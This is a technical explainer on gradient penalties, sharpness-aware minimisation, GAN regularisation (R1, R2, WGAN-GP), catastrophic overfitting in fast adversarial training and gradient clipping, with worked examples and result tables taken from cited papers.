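Rounding can move every weight at once by up to half the spacing between levels, so the change is bounded in the L-infinity norm. The matching penalty is on the L1 norm of the parameter gradient. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) use this penalty in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*. They also penalise the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the activations, the values passed between layers, because quantisation rounds those too.

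They argue that an L2 penalty is too weak for this purpose. With 10 million weights, the L1 norm can be about 3,200 times the L2 norm, a much larger gap than for small images. This argument probably overstates the danger, because real rounding errors are closer to random than to the worst case. However, the L1 penalty also did better in the experiments.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with weights and activations rounded to the same number of bits. Quantisation-aware fine-tuning, the usual alternative, simulates the rounding during training.

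| Training | Unrounded | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.7% | 69.2% | 63.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 gradient penalty | 68.3% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| L1 gradient penalty | 70.1% | 69.9% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| L1 gradient penalty, stronger | 64.0% | 63.8% | 61.2% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuned for 8 bits | – | 70.1% | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned for 4 bits | – | – | – | 57.5% |

Fine-tuning a network for the number of bits it would run at beat the gradient penalty at every precision. The penalty's advantage is that one set of weights works at several precisions, so a phone could, for instance, switch to a coarser version of the model when its battery runs low. By contrast, the network fine-tuned for 8 bits did worse at 6 bits than the network with no special training.

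Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the milder L1 penalty's failure at 4 bits to its strength, which they had set as high as possible without losing unrounded accuracy. Curvature probably contributes too. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the spacing about 16 times as wide, which multiplies the first-order damage by about 16 and the second-order damage, which depends on curvature, by about 256. The team considered penalising the second-order term directly, but even computing its worst case under an L-infinity limit is NP-hard.

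Results on CIFAR-10 were better. A network similar to VGG, an older convolutional design, fell from 92.5% to 11.5% accuracy when trained without a penalty and rounded to 4 bits. It kept 63.9% with the L2 penalty and 86.0% with the L1 penalty, and the L1 penalty did not reduce unrounded accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on the same images, accuracy at 4 bits rose only from 84.0% to 87.6%, because the network trained without a penalty already tolerated the rounding well.

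The L1 penalty slows training because it requires double backpropagation. It increased the time for one pass through ImageNet from 33 minutes to 4 hours 45 minutes, so the team used it only for the last 15 passes or for a short period of fine-tuning.

### Language models

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test on language models. The team pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million weights using SAM or AdamW, the standard optimiser, then rounded or perturbed the weights or fine-tuned the models. SAM models usually started with a similar or slightly higher loss, but their loss rose less after these changes.

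For a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens (word pieces), rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 after training with AdamW and by 0.08 after training with SAM. With 192 billion training tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on the original data by about 0.5 for AdamW and 0.1 for SAM when both performed equally well on code. Models trained with SAM also tolerated random Gaussian noise in their weights better than those trained with AdamW.

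The team then tried SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about one billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it for another 50 billion tokens with each optimiser and measured its average score on ten benchmarks before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

| Optimiser | Average before | Average after | Grade-school maths before | Grade-school maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
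| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

Watts and colleagues describe this as 40% less degradation, measuring both models against the AdamW starting score. About three quarters of SAM's advantage comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, which tests grade-school maths. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.8 with SAM.

In fine-tuning at this scale, SAM reduced the loss of benchmark performance by 31% and 22% on two mathematical datasets and by 35% on a dataset of instructions, but did not help on a dataset about music. Using SAM throughout training would roughly double the computation. Using it only for the last tenth, when the learning rate (the size of the update steps) falls, added about 10% and kept much of the benefit in the smaller models.

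To check that curvature was responsible, the team measured it along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights and found that it was lower in the SAM models. Half this curvature times the squared distance usually overestimated the damage, and by more when the weights moved further, so the second-order formula is a rough upper limit here rather than an accurate forecast.

Most of SAM's extra computation is avoidable. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) combines SAM with Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, and reuses the previous step's gradient for the uphill move, so a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,001 gradient calculations instead of 2,000.

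The learning rate also affects curvature, even without a penalty. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights in copies of open language models saved during training. The models had up to 32 billion weights. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion, the damage from rounding stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the learning rate fell. In a smaller model they trained themselves, the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue also rose when the learning rate fell.

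Higher learning rates reduced the damage from rounding, often without making the unrounded model worse. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped. In a model with 160 million weights, averaging gave a lower loss after rounding to 3 bits than any run that reduced the learning rate in the usual way. Watts and colleagues also found that raising the peak learning rate made models more tolerant of rounding and noise, even when it made the original model worse.

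These findings complicate the claim that long training makes models fragile. Watts and colleagues found that AdamW models became more sensitive when trained on more tokens, but they also used lower learning rates for the longer runs, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens down to 0.0003 at 192 billion. The lower rates may explain part of the growing fragility. They do not affect the comparison between SAM and AdamW, because both used the same rate at each length.

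### The same function with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a basic objection to measuring sharpness in weight space in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights entering a unit by a positive number c and divide the weights leaving it by c without changing the function the network computes. This rescaling does change the derivatives with respect to the weights, so the same function can have an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

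The earlier network that multiplies its input by a and then by b shows the effect. Let the input and target both be 1 and the loss be ½(ab − 1)². Both networks below have zero loss.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after the worst shift of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Loss after both weights grow by 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

This is a serious problem for the theory that flat minima generalise better, since both networks make the same predictions on new data. It matters less for tolerance to weight changes of a fixed size, because the second network is more fragile to a shift of 0.1. However, many changes in practice scale with the weights. Quantisation methods usually divide the weights into small groups and adjust the spacing between levels to the range of each group, so the last row of the table is the better guide.

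Kwon and colleagues proposed Adaptive SAM (ASAM) in 2021 to address the objection. It scales the permitted change in each weight by that weight's size. To first order, the largest increase in the loss is then ρ times the length of the vector whose entries are wᵢgᵢ, each weight multiplied by its gradient. Rescaling multiplies a weight by c and divides its gradient by c, so the product stays the same.

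*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling single neurons can still change some corrected flatness measures, and calls the general problem unsolved. Such rescaling does not change ASAM's products, because ASAM scales every weight separately. But invariance to rescaling does not cover the more general ways of rewriting a network's parameters that Dinh and colleagues also consider.

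### Does SAM also help against input attacks?

SAM gives some protection against very small input attacks, but much less than adversarial training. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 32/255 (about 0.125).

| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
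| Ordinary gradient descent | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| Adam, an adaptive optimiser | 93.9% | 13.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit of 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |

Tolerance to weight changes and tolerance to input changes are linked through the first layer. For one input x and a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W, let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's parameter gradient has length ‖b‖·‖x‖, and the input gradient is Wᵀb, whose length is at most ‖b‖ times the largest singular value of W. Shrinking b therefore reduces both. But a penalty on the parameter gradient does not limit W, so the input gradient can stay large.

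Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simplified linear model that has one reliable feature and many weak ones. Adversarial training and SAM both increase the relative weight on the reliable feature, but SAM increases it only slightly. For example, if each weak feature has a mean of 0.2 and both methods use a perturbation limit of 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM increases it by about 0.7%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) notes that this theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes and Gaussian data, and extends the link to deep networks with many classes.

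The attack in these tests was also very small, about the same length as the average change that caused Finlay and Oberman's ordinary CIFAR-10 network to misclassify an image. Their strongest L2 input-gradient penalty raised that average to 0.81. SAM's main advantage is that it did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.5 reached 77.8% on clean images and 30.1% under attack. Adversarial training with a limit of only 16/255 reached 74.3% and 57.9%, so its accuracy was 3.5 points lower on clean images but nearly twice as high under attack.

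ASAM helped less than SAM on CIFAR-10, with 40.4% accuracy under attack at ρ = 0.4, although the same ρ allows different weight changes in the two methods. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and attacked it by replacing words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of a stronger one from 84.1% to 74.5%.

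## Can a gradient penalty keep training from collapsing?

A gradient penalty can prevent some collapses, but the guarantees are narrow, and methods that need less computation sometimes work as well. The risk of collapse is high when a network's training inputs depend on the state of training. In a generative adversarial network, a penalty on the critic's input gradient can make training converge instead of oscillating endlessly, though the proof covers only training that starts near the solution. In single-step adversarial training, a penalty on changes in the gradient's direction prevents a sudden loss of robustness but makes training about three times slower.

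### Why GANs depend on an input gradient

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The critic, or discriminator, scores each sample to separate real samples from generated ones. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between its scores for real and generated samples, and adjusts the generator so that its samples score as real.

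The generator learns about the data only through the critic's input gradient, which is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the generated sample. By the chain rule, this gradient is a factor in every update to the generator's weights. The generator stops learning if the gradient is zero, and a single update can ruin it if the gradient is huge. GANs also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample.

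One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, requires a critic with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its inventors enforced this with weight clipping, which confines every weight to a fixed range and is different from gradient clipping. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that weight clipping produced overly simple critics whose weights piled up at the two ends of the range. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three ranges tested.

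They replaced weight clipping with a penalty on the critic,

λ·(‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²,

where D is the critic's score, λ is 10, and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The target is 1 because the best critic allowed by the Lipschitz limit has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. As with classifiers, the penalty acts only at sampled points and does not guarantee the Lipschitz constant.

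Gulrajani and colleagues tested the method by training 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures. With the penalty, 189 reached an Inception score (a measure of image quality and variety) above 5, compared with 42 for standard GAN training. The two methods also used different losses, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. They caution that they designed the set of architectures to show where their method succeeds.

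### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a GAN with only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN, to show why training can fail to settle. Every real sample is the number 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the critic gives an input x the score ψx, where a positive score marks a sample as generated. The solution is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the real data and the critic scores every input 0.

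The critic raises f(ψθ) and the generator lowers it, where f(t) = −log(1 + e^−t) is the usual GAN loss. With very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

θ′ = −f′(ψθ)·ψ and ψ′ = f′(ψθ)·θ.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The critic's slope grows and pushes θ down towards its correct value, 0. The slope is largest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The slope then has to change sign before θ can come back, and the cycle repeats. If we multiply the first equation by θ and the second by ψ, the results add to zero, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the parameters circle the solution forever.

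Near the solution, f′(ψθ) is close to f′(0) = 0.5, and the system is approximately linear. Its matrix of derivatives has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), with eigenvalues ±0.5i, whose real part is zero. The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether the distance from the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast the parameters rotate.

Real training takes finite steps, which makes things worse. If both parameters move at once with a learning rate of 0.1, each step near the solution multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 1.00125. After 1,000 steps, they are about 3.5 times as far away. If the parameters take turns moving, they stay in a stable cycle but still don't converge.

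Mescheder and colleagues fix this with a penalty whose target is zero. The **R1 penalty** is

(γ/2)·(average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real samples).

In the Dirac-GAN, the critic's slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is γψ²/2 and adds −γψ to the rate at which ψ changes. The second row of the matrix becomes (0.5, −γ), and the eigenvalues are

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

The real part is negative for every positive γ, so the parameters now approach the solution. The best value of γ is 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 here.

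| γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles forever |
| 0.5 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | Spirals in |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Approaches fastest, without rotating |
| 4 | −0.06 and −3.94 | Approaches slowly, without rotating |

With γ = 0.5, each full turn reduces the distance from the solution by about 97%. With γ = 4, the penalty flattens the critic so much that the generator gets little signal.

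Training with Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty does not converge on this example. The penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1 or −1, so the critic keeps pushing the generator away even when the generator matches the data exactly. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well in practice.

Larger GANs can have the same problem. Natural images probably occupy a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible pixel values. The ordinary GAN loss does not penalise the critic for sloping at right angles to that part, so nothing removes the slope once the generator is correct.

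For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small enough. The proof also assumes the generator can reproduce the data exactly. The result also holds for R2, the same penalty applied to generated samples. In their image experiments, GANs without a penalty quickly suffered mode collapse, while R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

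### R1 can fail early in training

A GAN starts training far from the solution, where the proof does not apply. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this matters in practice. They trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, in which each image contains three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They used the standard loss and a relativistic loss, which compares each generated sample's score with that of a real sample.

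| Loss | Penalty | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | R1 | Training diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

With the relativistic loss and R1 alone, training still diverged when γ was varied from 0.1 to 100. When it diverged, the critic's gradient exploded on generated samples. R1 penalises the gradient only on real samples, and early in training the generated samples look very different, so a powerful critic can be flat on real samples and extremely steep on generated ones. R2 penalises the gradient on generated samples too. The penalties stopped the divergence, but only the relativistic loss eliminated the missing combinations, which suggests that these are separate problems.

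R1 alone is sometimes enough. The face generator StyleGAN2 uses it, and a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2 trained stably with R1 in the same team's experiments. The team's own model, R3GAN, uses both penalties. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images. Lower scores are better. On 256 by 256 pixel faces, the fully trained R3GAN scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

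Most of that improvement came from a more modern architecture. In shorter runs, the new loss and penalties lowered the FID of the stripped-down model only from 12.46 to 11.65, and architectural changes then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that stable training made those changes possible. Smooth activations such as the GELU made the FID worse, although they helped ImageNet classifiers train with a gradient penalty.

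### Critics with many scores

Some critics produce a separate score for each part of an image. Researchers commonly apply R1 to these critics by averaging the scores and penalising the gradient of the average. Li, You and Huang (2026) point out in *ROAD* that this can miss large sensitivities. If two scores have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), their average has a gradient of zero, so the penalty is zero. Their Jacobian R1 instead averages the squared lengths of the separate gradients, which gives 9 in this example. They estimate it with one random vector of +1s and −1s per image, much as Hoffman and colleagues did for classifiers.

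They used it to turn SDXL, a text-to-image model that normally needs many steps, into a generator that needs only one. Their critic is a transformer that takes randomly mixed features from a fixed image-recognition network as input. The table shows the effects of the penalty, redrawing the random mixing every 5,000 training steps, and limiting how much each critic layer can amplify its input.

| Limits on amplification | Random mixing | Penalty | FID |
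|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed | R1 on the average score | Training collapsed |
| Yes | Fixed | R1 on the average score | 14.54 |
| Yes | Fixed | Jacobian R1 | 13.62 |
| Yes | Redrawn | R1 on the average score | 12.08 |
| Yes | Redrawn | Jacobian R1 | 11.03 |

Jacobian R1 improved the FID by about one point in both comparisons, and redrawing the mixing improved it by about 2.5. The limits on amplification prevented collapse. With them in place, a critic with no gradient penalty still trained, though its FID fluctuated more. This fits the fact that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An approximate penalty that avoids double backpropagation took less compute per step but gave a worse FID, 14.49.

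### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also collapse, because the network learns from attacks computed from its own gradients. The risk is greatest with FGSM, which computes each attack in a single step. In **catastrophic overfitting**, the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting FGSM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the permitted distance of it. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so gradients at neighbouring points had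 become almost perpendicular.

FGSM finds the worst change only if the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the permitted region. When the loss surface bends sharply, the single step can pass over points of high loss and land where the loss is low. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network that resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 but not 2/255.

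Training can collapse even when very little of the network changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

A popular remedy is to start FGSM from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this works mainly by shortening the average perturbation. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy against attacks of 8/255, compared with 45.6% for the random start. The random start raised the largest attack size that avoided collapse from 6/255 to only 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

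Keeping the weights small does not solve the problem either. In ablations for *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), L2 regularisation failed to preserve robustness, and weight clipping helped only partly and was unstable.

### GradAlign

GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, targets the bending directly. It adds to the FGSM training loss

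λ·(1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))),

where η is a random change within the permitted distance. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and λ if they are perpendicular.

Unlike the penalties in earlier sections, GradAlign does not depend on the gradient's length. In the logistic regression example, the input gradient for a given label always points in the same direction, so GradAlign is zero however large the weights are. It therefore does not make a network less sensitive by itself. It keeps the one-step attack accurate, and training on that attack makes the network more robust.

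FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10, even with attacks of 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 epochs. GradAlign also prevented collapse in training with two PGD steps, which can fail at larger attack sizes. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in plain FGSM training at 2/255 or 4/255, so the penalty was unnecessary there. Other networks may still collapse, since the Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on one-step attacks lost its robustness to PGD.

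The main drawback is double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than FGSM alone. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same network and settings. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise, ELLE penalises departures from local linearity, and LIET removes information about the label from the attack.

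| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 49 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign's robust accuracy in about a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign was even slower than multi-step training (10.0 hours against 7.9) and less robust (17.9% against 19.8%).

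Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the best validation result, not the final one, which partly hides collapses in these figures. Plain FGSM therefore scores 37.3% instead of nearly zero. ELLE's scores have a low average and a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that one run collapsed.

### Cheaper ways to prevent the collapse

SORA, a method by Teymourian and colleagues, uses gradient alignment as a warning signal instead of a penalty. Single-step training already computes one gradient to build the attack. The backward pass that updates the weights gives a second gradient, at the attacked image, with almost no extra computation. SORA uses both to calculate v, the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, v is 1.

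The next attack's maximum step is then 0.02/(1 − v), capped at twice the permitted change. When the permitted change is 8/255, the cap applies if v is above about 0.68. The maximum step is about 10/255 when v is 0.5 and about 5/255 when v is zero. The formula comes from treating the loss as a quadratic curve and finding where its slope reaches zero. SORA uses a running average of v and draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and the maximum.

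SORA's advantage was clearest on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA led N-FGSM by only 18.6% to 15.5%. SORA used the same settings throughout, but the team found no settings for the rival methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a fast method will be stable on other data.

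Another approach changes the norm that limits the attack. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, even where the gradient is almost zero. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, argue that collapse occurs when such steps meet a gradient concentrated on a few values. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which acts as an effective number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an effective number of 300 means that the FGSM step is about 72° from the gradient. Their method lowers p, the order of the norm, when the gradient is concentrated, which brings the step closer to the gradient without extra noise or a penalty. When they kept p fixed, low values prevented collapse but gave less robustness to L-infinity attacks.

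*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. During one collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, but a network using a running average of the weights stayed at 44–46%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. Along that line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does little to reverse the drift.

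Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method penalises the squared difference between the scores of the clean and attacked images. This is similar to a Jacobian penalty, but it uses finite differences and needs no double backpropagation. Measuring the difference from the attack's random start instead of the clean image led to gradient masking and destroyed the robustness.

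Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four collapsed with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.5%, about the same as multi-step training, with roughly half the computation. The timing of resets mattered in the one run that needed them, where raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the first reset by one epoch and final accuracy fell from 50.6% to 7.9%. Resets also did not prevent plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the average of the weights drifts along with them. Pan notes that four successes are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

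## How does gradient clipping work, and what does it bound?

Gradient clipping caps the length of the parameter gradient, which limits how far each update of plain gradient descent can move the weights. It does not limit how sensitive the network is to that movement, or how large the weights eventually become. The limit doesn't apply directly to Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales gradients itself. Clipping can speed up training and protect it from extreme gradients, but it can stop training from reaching the best weights.

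### The rule and its origin

If g is the gradient for a batch and C is the clipping threshold, clipping replaces g with

g·min(1, C/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the L2 norm. A gradient no longer than C stays the same, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. For example, (30, 40) has length 50, so clipping at C = 1 turns it into (0.6, 0.8).

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) introduced this rule for networks that read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Gradients in such networks can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. For example, if a network multiplies its state by a single weight w 50 times, a starting state of 1 becomes w⁵⁰. The derivative of the final state with respect to w is 50w⁴⁹, which is 0.29 at w = 0.9, 50 at w = 1 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1.

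If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at w = 1.1 is about 621,000. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one unclipped step moves w from 1.1 to −61, where the final state is about 10⁸⁹. Clipping the gradient at 10 limits each step to 0.001, and about 100 steps bring w to within 0.001 of the correct value.

Pascanu and colleagues describe the loss surface where gradients explode as a steep wall beside a wide, smooth valley. They suggest that curvature usually explodes along with the gradient. A full-length step from the wall can throw the weights far out of the valley, while a step shortened by clipping returns them to smooth ground.

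In experiments on predicting the next character of a text, clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character and the training error from 1.46 to 1.34. Because both errors usually fell, the researchers concluded that clipping solves an optimisation problem and does not act as a regulariser. A gradient penalty, by contrast, changes the objective.

They recommend choosing a threshold by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates. *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (You and Liu, 2025) notes that C = 1 has become a common default and attributes its success to gradient norms often clustering near 1. The same threshold can therefore be a poor choice for a model whose gradients have a different scale.

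### Variants of clipping

Pascanu and colleagues adapted their rule from Mikolov's earlier element-wise clipping, which limits each entry of the gradient separately. With a limit of 1, element-wise clipping turns (30, 40) into (1, 1), which points about 8° away from the original gradient. It also turns (100, 1) into (1, 1), which changes the direction by about 44°. Pascanu and colleagues still found that the two rules behaved similarly in practice.

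Other variants apply the threshold to different parts of the gradient:

| Variant | What the threshold C limits | Longest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The whole gradient | C |
| Element-wise | Each entry | C√N for N weights |
| Per-layer | Each layer's gradient | C√K for K layers |
| Per-example | Each example's gradient, before averaging | C |
| Spectral | Each singular value of a layer's gradient matrix | C√d for one layer, where d is the matrix's smaller dimension |

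Global clipping is the usual choice, but a large gradient in one layer can shrink the gradients in all the others. If one layer's gradient is (30, 40) and another's is (0, 0.5), global clipping at 1 divides both by about 50 and almost stops the second layer from learning. Per-layer clipping leaves the second gradient unchanged, but it changes the direction of the overall gradient. You and Liu write that gradients in different layers of a transformer can differ in size by more than a factor of ten. Some methods therefore adapt each layer's threshold during training.

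Per-example clipping limits how much one example can contribute to a batch. If 99 examples have a gradient of 0.5 and one has a gradient of −1,000, their average is about −9.5. Global clipping at 1 turns that average into −1, so the outlier still determines the direction. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging reduces the outlier to −1 and gives an average of 0.485. DP-SGD, a method for protecting the privacy of training data, combines per-example clipping with random noise.

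Spectral clipping treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and caps its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For a diagonal matrix with entries 50 and 0.5, ordinary clipping at 1 shrinks both entries, giving 1 and 0.01, whereas spectral clipping shrinks only the first, giving 1 and 0.5.

Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms*, proposed spectral clipping after an experiment with GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They replaced a few likely tokens with tokens to which the model gave a probability of about one in ten million. The largest singular values of the gradient matrices rose sharply, while most of the others barely changed. In their training experiments, spectral clipping did better than ordinary clipping with three optimisers, including Adam.

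### Limits on the weights and outputs

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each update subtracts η times the clipped gradient from the weights. The clipped gradient has length at most C, so each update moves the weights by at most ηC. By the triangle inequality, T updates move the weights by at most TηC, and they reach that distance only if they all point the same way. With η = 0.1 and C = 1, for example, 1,000 updates can move the weights by at most 100.

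The same limit can slow training. If the best weights are a distance R from the starting point, reaching them takes at least R/(ηC) steps, as Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) point out in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*.

Momentum raises the limit on update length because each update also includes earlier gradients, with older ones weighted less. With the common decay factor of 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so an update can be up to 10ηC long.

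A limit on the weight change also gives a limit on the output change, provided we know how sensitive the output is to the weights. If s is the gradient of an output with respect to the weights, then to first order one update changes that output by at most

ηC·‖s‖.

In the logistic regression example, the score is w·x, so s is the input x = (1, 0.5), whose length is 1.118. With η = 0.1 and C = 1, one update changes the score by at most 0.112. This limit is exact because the score is linear in the weights. In a deep network, curvature can make the change larger than the first-order estimate.

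Clipping does not limit the sensitivity ‖s‖. With the rescaled inputs from the first section, x = (100, 50), one update can change the score by up to 11.2.

The final weights can also grow without limit, because TηC increases with the length of training. If we train the logistic regression model only on this example, in its original units, larger weights always lower the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Clipping at 1 has no effect, because the parameter gradient starts at 0.30 and then shrinks.

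The clipping threshold C does not put a fixed limit on how much the loss can change. To first order, a clipped update with learning rate η lowers the loss on its batch by ηC‖g‖, where g is the gradient before clipping. Clipping shortens the step but leaves the slope of the loss at ‖g‖, so a short step can still change the loss a lot where the slope is steep. This differs from the decrease of ηC² that You and Liu give, which would be a fixed maximum.

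Clipping has a useful connection with warm-up, as You and Liu point out. Both control the length of an update, η‖g‖. Warm-up does this through the learning rate η, which starts low and rises gradually, while clipping does it through the gradient norm ‖g‖.

### Why Adam is different

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Each update moves the weight by

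α·m/(√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. With the default settings, m averages over roughly the last 10 steps and v over roughly the last 1,000.

Clipping changes Adam's path only when it shortens some gradients more than others. If every gradient doubles, m and √v both double, and the update stays the same apart from a tiny effect of ε. For example, if every gradient in a run has length 50, clipping at 1 divides them all by 50 and clipping at 2 divides them all by 25, but Adam takes practically the same steps in both cases.

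With or without clipping, Adam usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate α per step. For a model with a billion weights and α = 0.001, an update in which every weight moves by α has a length of about 32. With the same learning rate and a clipping threshold of C = 1, a plain gradient descent update has a length of at most 0.001.

Kingma and Ba gave a maximum of about 3.2α with the default settings, for a weight whose gradient had been zero until the current step. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) corrects this to about 7.3α for the same settings, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to cover every possible history of gradients.

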